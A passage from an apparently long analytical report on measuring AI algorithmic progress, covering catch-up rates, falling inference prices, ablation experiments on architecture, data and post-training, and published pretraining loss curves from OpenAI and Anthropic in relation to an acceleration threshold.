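Another analysis, posted online in December 2025, applied this approach to models from 2023 to 2025. It took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. The analyst chose the weights by judging how much each level could be trusted.

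One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a figure in that range. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year.

A critic objected that the results depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were commonly thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The analyst removed both models and repeated the calculation. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, though removing just two models had still lowered the average by a large amount.

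The critic's other objections are stronger. Developers may have tuned newer models for the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which substitute compute used when answering for training compute. The rates at individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with one underlying trend. The method also selects the model with the least training compute at each score level, so it is likely to select any model whose compute has been badly underestimated. In an early version of the analysis, such errors had pushed the result to about 200-fold.

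Despite their disagreement, both sides thought that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up, and their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, at 20-fold and about 13-fold. The analyst's overall estimate was also 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The evidence for catch-up of 10-fold a year or more is noisy but fairly good. The catch-up rate helps estimate how soon other developers can match a model that is dangerous today, but it is much less useful for estimating how fast the best model improves. If Anthropic had put the 60-fold catch-up figure into its 2025 formula, the baseline would have been about 250-fold a year and the threshold more than 60,000-fold.

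### Why falling prices measure something else

Other recent estimates of AI's efficiency are about cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

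A price index measures the cost of using a model, which can fall even if training becomes less efficient. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one half the size, trained on four times as much text, and the two perform equally well. The new model takes twice as much compute to train, since training compute is proportional to size times text, but only about half as much to run. The index would show progress even though training had become less efficient.

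Prices also depend on chips and competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early drop came from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

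Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove these other influences. They calculated the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, by the number of tokens a model used. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. For a given level of performance, the price of running a benchmark fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025.

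They then looked only at open-weight models. Because anyone can download and run these models, competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the hardware. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms contributed about 3-fold a year. This is much smaller than the headline fall in prices, and it measures gains in running models, not in training them.

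Whether prices are falling depends on which price is measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of an unchanged model fell by about 10 per cent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's quality-adjusted rate of decline is much lower than Roodman and Bye's, probably in part because they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score.

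Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but changed the yearly price trend by a factor of about 1.6. The same problem could affect the capability regressions, because a benchmark-based rate of progress can be wrong even when different sets of benchmarks rank the models similarly.

### What the baseline does to the threshold

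For Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the important number is the yearly growth of effective compute before any acceleration. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic assumed, and software (algorithms and post-training) improves s-fold, then

effective compute at twice the normal speed = (4.2 × s)²

Because of the square, a fivefold uncertainty in s, from 4-fold to 20-fold, becomes a 25-fold uncertainty in the threshold.

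| Yearly growth from software | Normal growth in effective compute | Growth at twice the speed | Speed-up required from software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (pretraining only) | 12-fold | 140-fold | 3.4 times |
| 4-fold | 17-fold | 280-fold | 3.0 times |
| 6-fold | 25-fold | 640-fold | 2.8 times |
| 8.4-fold (Anthropic, 2025) | 35-fold | 1,200-fold | 2.7 times |
| 20-fold | 84-fold | 7,000-fold | 2.5 times |

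The full range of statistical estimates for software growth, from 1-fold to 50-fold, would put the threshold anywhere between 18-fold and 44,000-fold. Compute growth is also uncertain. With 6-fold growth from software, lowering compute growth from 4.2-fold to 3-fold cuts the threshold from about 640-fold to 324-fold.

A fixed trigger of 1,000-fold could therefore have been either too strict or too lenient. A 1,000-fold year requires almost two and a half times the normal pace if software normally improves 4-fold a year, but just over one and a half times if it improves 20-fold. On the central estimate of 6-fold, the trigger is about right, at 2.1 times the normal pace, but this is partly luck, because Anthropic had guessed the contribution of post-training.

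The last column of the table varies much less. Whatever the baseline, software has to improve roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as normal to double the overall pace, if compute keeps growing at its usual rate. An error in the baseline raises or lowers both the normal software rate and the rate needed for doubling, so much of it cancels out in the ratio.

In the equation behind the 6-fold estimate, the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute is the yearly rise in the capability score divided by k. If that rise doubles from 0.55 to 1.10, yearly growth in effective compute goes from about 100-fold to almost 10,000-fold if k is 0.12, and from 16-fold to about 240-fold if k is 0.20. A 1,000-fold trigger would therefore detect the doubling if k is 0.12 but miss it if k is 0.20.

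This is a good argument for stating the threshold as a ratio, as Anthropic has done since February 2026. But the ratio is only as reliable as the capability score. If developers begin to tune their models more heavily for benchmarks, or let them use much more compute to answer, the score can rise faster even if training is not improving any faster.

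## Controlled experiments on algorithms, data and post-training

Records of past models rarely isolate the effect of a single change, but researchers can isolate it by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. An ablation is an experiment in which they remove or replace a single component to measure its effect.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe how to calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain by comparing two models trained with the same compute, one with the technique and one without. This requires a scaling curve for the old method, so careful researchers train the baseline at several sizes. Reflection AI, which built the open-weight model Beam, does this by testing each proposed change on a "ladder" of smaller models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).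 These models have about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one piece of text), compared with 23 billion in the full model. The company adopts a change only if its gain over the baseline holds up across the ladder and it does not harm stability or test results.

Reflection ignores effects of less than 5 per cent, because chance differences between runs can produce them. Even a 5 per cent gain is hard to detect, because with a scaling exponent of about 0.09 it lowers the reducible loss by less than half a per cent.

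### Rebuilding the gains from algorithms

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT group led by Hans Gundlach tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain reported by Ho and colleagues by measuring the contributions of individual changes. The group swapped components of a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for alternatives and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

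| Component | Gain from the newer or better version |
|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal signals (normalisation) | 1.87-fold |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters (optimiser) | 1.67-fold |
| How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44-fold |
| How strongly each unit responds to its input (activation function) | 1.17-fold |
| How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05-fold |

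None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their gains did not multiply. Four improvements had an expected combined gain of 3.55-fold, but the group measured only 1.33-fold when it reversed all four at once. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each new part helped.

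The Transformer itself had replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one unit at a time. The group measured a 7.9-fold gain for the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. It then multiplied the measured gain by estimates from other research: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for tokenisers, which split text into units. The total was only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

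Most of the missing gain appeared when the group trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

A second gain that depends on scale came from rebalancing model size and data. An influential 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The MIT group calculated that this correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency by 2023. The calculation assumes that developers had been following the 2020 law, which is unclear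 for many models.

These two changes and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold. The two changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. The statistical estimate is 6.5 times larger, and the difference could come from data, tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond them. If the gap between the two scaling exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. There is also little research on how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

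Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and that threshold is 17 times the size of the MIT group's largest model. This is a serious reason to doubt the small gains in the table. It matters less for the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers, because the difference was large and grew across the range the group tested.

### Gains that grow with scale

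An earlier experiment, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, separated innovations that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on compute. A method that only shifts the scaling curve saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but one that makes the curve steeper has no single efficiency ratio because its savings vary with scale.

Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP, and their reducible losses fall with compute with exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the values the MIT group measured for LSTMs and Transformers. If a developer gives the new method k times as much compute, the old one needs k^(0.093/0.067), or about k^1.39, times as much to match its performance.

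| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^16 | None |
| 10^18 | 6 × 10^18 | 6-fold |
| 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 36-fold |
| 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 210-fold |

The MIT group gives the example of a company that trains the same design every year with more compute. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

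Effective compute has the same problem because it is defined relative to a baseline method. If effective compute grows 35-fold in a year against a Transformer baseline, the same progress is about 140-fold against an LSTM. Over two years, the growth is 1,225-fold against the Transformer and about 19,000-fold against the LSTM. Anthropic's 1,000-fold trigger therefore had a clear meaning only for a particular baseline.

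The ratio between two growth rates depends less on the choice of baseline. Switching to an LSTM baseline multiplies the logarithm of every year's growth by the same 1.39, so a doubling of the pace remains a doubling, at least when both curves are simple power laws with a known floor. The switch does change the share of growth attributed to better methods. On Anthropic's 2025 figures, that share would rise from 60 to 71 per cent on a logarithmic scale, because all of the additional growth would count as better methods.

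Dependence on scale also makes it harder for AI to speed up progress without more chips. Using an earlier version of the MIT group's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares actual progress between 2017 and 2025 with a world in which training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. In that world, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the progress would have come from the Transformer. Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency progress includes only the gain that does not depend on scale, about 2.6-fold over eleven years, and would put the returns to research at about 0.1.

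The dependence on compute may be stronger than the MIT group thought. The group treated mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. But future methods need not resemble past ones. Larger runs might make better methods easier to notice, and a new method that works well at today's scale could bring a large gain without more compute.

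### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Developers improve training data by filtering out poor text, removing duplicates and choosing the mixture of sources. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Its final mixture was about 35 per cent English web text, 35 per cent code and 24 per cent science and mathematics. Filtering can easily remove useful text. Widely used quality rules would have discarded more than 80 per cent of the technical web text that Reflection kept.

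Developers also train models on synthetic data, which AI models generate, often by rephrasing web pages. Training a model on data from a stronger one is a form of distillation.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", a label they tend to give to all progress that growth in compute does not explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI makes a similar point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. Progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but its architecture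 doesn't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this test. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

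| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both, as measured | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44-fold | 1.88-fold |

Patel and Han concluded that gains from data and gains from recipes are mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Their efficiency figures suggest more overlap. The newer recipe multiplied efficiency by only about 1.25 when the newer data was already in use, while the newer data multiplied it by about 4 when added to the newer recipe. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made (the Shapley method) attributes roughly 70 per cent of the combined gain to data.

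This supports Millidge, but only for the period after the Transformer. Patel and Han also found the best balance of model size and text for every combination, so their 2019 recipe got the benefit of Chinchilla scaling three years early. Patel and Han's comparison therefore excludes the two largest gains in the MIT group's account. The two experiments otherwise roughly agree, since both found that architectural changes after 2017 brought modest gains in efficiency.

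The results also depend on the choice of test. The MIT group measured loss on web text, where data aimed at mathematics or exam questions may not help. Such data does raise scores on the benchmarks Patel and Han used. On those benchmarks, the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because little of the Pile helps with everyday multiple-choice questions.

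Other comparisons of datasets show gains of a similar size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites DataComp-LM, a large 2024 study whose researchers claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their best dataset. Most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at training budgets between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP.

### Whether better data still helps at scale

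The benefit of filtering training data may shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and on five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter, DataComp-LM's, kept about 2 per cent. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filtered versions after enough training. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled.

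The amount of training compute at which unfiltered text beats filtered text rises quickly as the collection grows. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that it would be about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. Filtering should therefore still help today's companies, though perhaps by less than in small experiments. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports the same pattern for models trained on images and captions. Keeping only the best 10 to 20 per cent of the data worked best for short training, but keeping more of it worked better when training was twenty times as long.

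Repetition explains part of this. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times, with less benefit each time. A small experiment can miss the problem because a small model doesn't run out of fresh text. Reflection corrects for this by shrinking its datasets along with its models, so that each smaller model repeats each source about as often as the full-size model will.

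Data can also change the slope of a scaling curve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models trained without text about a chosen subject fell further behind on that subject as compute grew. If removing relevant text flattens the curve, adding it might make the curve steeper. The gain from better data would then vary with compute, so no single efficiency ratio would describe it either.

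Synthetic data could relieve the shortage of good text, but the experiments are less conclusive. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the prompt, the source text and the model that rephrased it, then trained a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. It used the best combination to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a better rephrasing model did not reliably produce better training text, and that simple approaches could bring little benefit or even do harm. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that tokens derived from a fixed collection lose value relative to fresh ones as scale increases.

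The importance of data could make the acceleration threshold either easier or harder to reach. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observes that automated researchers could test new datasets simply by running ablations, so this kind of progress might speed up a lot once AI does the work. But most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited.

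### Five sources of progress

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, sorts the possible sources of progress into five groups. Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers his figures as rough guesses, but the groups help show what an experiment that counts operations can detect.

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate | Effect on the number of operations |
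|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, plus less than 10-fold since 2018 | Reduces it |
| Methods for handling long texts | Very important, but no figure | Mainly saves memory |
| Tuning for particular chips and set-ups | Perhaps 3-fold to 20-fold, with a ceiling | Saves time and money instead |
| Data | Important, but no general figure | Reduces it |
| New kinds of training and use, such as reinforcement learning, images and tools | Not really a matter of efficiency | Makes new abilities possible |

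Efficiency gains from tuning software for chips are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, coordination problems reduce this to 40 per cent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers might reasonably claim a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But the growth of training compute already includes the additional chips running at 60 per cent, so multiplying it by 1.5 would exaggerate the growth of effective compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Anthropic's Amodei said in 2025 that algorithmic progress was perhaps fourfold a year.

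Byrnes checks these estimates against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's results but cost about $73 in computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. That 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), tuning (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a selected set of educational web pages. The example shows that the classification can account for a real case, but it doesn't measure the individual factors, because Byrnes chose them to fit the total.

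Patel and Han add that efficiency may be the wrong measure for much of the work on algorithms. Many innovations keep very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment would show almost no benefit from them, even if the largest models could not exist without them.

### Post-training

Davidson and colleagues applied the compute-equivalent gain to post-training. They used published results instead of running experiments, and those results often gave only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain was more than 20-fold on those tests.

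| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20-fold on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9-fold on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
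| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | 5-fold in science, over 67-fold in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Learning from human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900-fold at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

A single multiplier can mean very little, as the last row shows. No developer could have trained a model with 3,900 times as much compute, and none would have wanted to, because training on human feedback taught the model to follow instructions at far lower cost than scaling could. The same training gave no improvement on tests that didn't need this skill.

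Reasoning models are a later and more general case. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training, on a test of PhD-level science. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much compute, with a central value of about 10.

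Some of this gain comes from training and some from letting the model think for longer before it answers. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that each contributed about half. But even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the half credited to training probably includes some extra thinking. The comparison also assumes that reasoning training is the only difference between the two models, which outsiders cannot confirm.

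The gains were uneven. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on the science test. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and models gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and developers have put most effort into these. Benchmarks also tend to consist of such tasks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

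The average gain from a technique also depends on how it is calculated. If a technique gives a 100-fold gain on half of all tasks and no gain on the rest, the geometric mean is 10-fold and the arithmetic mean is about 50-fold. Anthropic's informal estimate of a 3-fold gain per year from post-training could be right for one set of tasks and badly wrong for another. Measuring pretraining loss instead doesn't solve the problem, because it misses all the gains from reinforcement learning.

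Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning point to a different difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, and different recipes have different ceilings. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), gives the formula from this research, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

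success rate = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent and B is 1. A fast recipe has a ceiling of 60 per cent and gets halfway there with one unit of compute. A slow recipe has a ceiling of 70 per cent but needs four units to get halfway. To reach a success rate of 40 per cent, the fast recipe needs 1 unit and the slow one 2.7. To reach 59 per cent, the fast recipe needs 39 units and the slow one 14. Beyond 60 per cent, no amount of compute is enough for the fast recipe, so the slow recipe's compute-equivalent gain is infinite. A company that compared the two only in short, low-compute runs would wrongly choose the fast recipe, because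 those runs would not show that the slow one does better with more compute.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the base model. In the same research, a large mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes gets right, so a model that almost never solves a task has little to learn from. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence. A clean test would be hard to design, because reinforcement learning follows many other stages of training and its main benefit may be on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

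Post-training also now uses substantial compute. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. Beam's results were still improving as Reflection added compute. When post-training uses this much compute, the gain has to be adjusted for it. A technique that matches the effect of ten times as much pretraining compute, but doubles total compute, gives a net gain of only 5-fold.

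### What public experiments leave out

The largest training runs in Patel and Han's experiment used 10^19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than the largest models used. Small experiments can overstate or understate how well an innovation works at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Researchers who test only small models may also miss innovations that would look useless in a small model but valuable in a large one.

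Outsiders also cannot test methods that companies keep secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates statistically how much these methods matter. Developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given capability, while improvements shared across the industry reduced that compute only 7.5-fold over the period studied. Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute could explain some of the difference between developers. If even a small part of that difference is real, experiments with public methods could miss most of what the leading companies gained in a year.

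Interactions between improvements affect the threshold more directly, because Anthropic obtained its 2025 baseline by multiplying separate estimates for compute, algorithms and post-training. In Patel and Han's experiment, the combined gain from data and recipes was only about 72 per cent of the product of their separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms and post-training overlap to the same degree, their joint contribution falls from 8.4-fold a year to 4.6-fold, which lowers the baseline from 35-fold to about 19-fold and the trigger from 1,225-fold to about 370-fold. A developer could measure the real overlap by giving old and new pretrained models the same post-training at several sizes. Reflection similarly tests for interactions within pretraining by periodically combining many proposed changes, training the next-largest model on the ladder with all of them, and checking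 whether the result matches its projection.

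## Pretraining loss as a direct measure

Leading AI companies know the loss of the models they train, so they can measure what their secret methods achieve in pretraining, but they rarely publish these losses. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, and twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

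### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested its base models, which have had only pretraining, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. It reports log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. On average, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, compared with 2.1 for the mathematics model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

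The loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

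Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, but OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, so the ratio depends heavily on which ones are included. Across three of OpenAI's strongest base models, loss fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and about 0.067 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly four times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's own range as 4 to 10 times.

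The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. It may also not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though that happened too early to explain a bend in 2026. Ord objects more specifically that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found them strongly correlated. This makes it less likely that training on more code explains the whole bend, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

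Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, the rate since February, the loss of OpenAI's best internal model would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. Pachocki also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI to contribute to those advances.

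A smooth curve makes the next model's loss fairly easy to forecast, but not its abilities. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures cover its models since Claude 1, including three that it has not released. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
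|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
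| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally. By August, the company had an unreleased model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anyone who tracks only released models will therefore notice an acceleration some months late.

Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, but much less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November model. Even this may overstate the acceleration, because the later period ends with an internal model, while the earlier one ends with a model that Anthropic had probably finished some time before announcing it.

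Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that figure. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

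These statements matter for the acceleration threshold because growth in compute was the largest factor in Anthropic's 2025 baseline. If compute in the best training runs stopped growing and all progress came from better methods, those methods would have to improve only twice as fast, instead of 2.7 times as fast, to double the pace of progress. The statements also cast doubt on laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering them to 10^25.

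### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning and excludes any benefit from letting the model reason at length before it answers. Anthropic compared loss with the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and found large differences in ability between models with the same loss.

| Model | Loss on its developer's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
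| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower because it lacked o3's reasoning training. A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

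The relationship between loss and the AECI also varies among recent models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, loss fell six times as much, but the index rose by 6.9 points. A given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed rise in the index, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not imply a sevenfold acceleration in capability. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the Epoch index had not sped up nearly as much as OpenAI's loss.

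Ivanov tried to measure how much capability improves when loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a linear equation that predicts a finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast.

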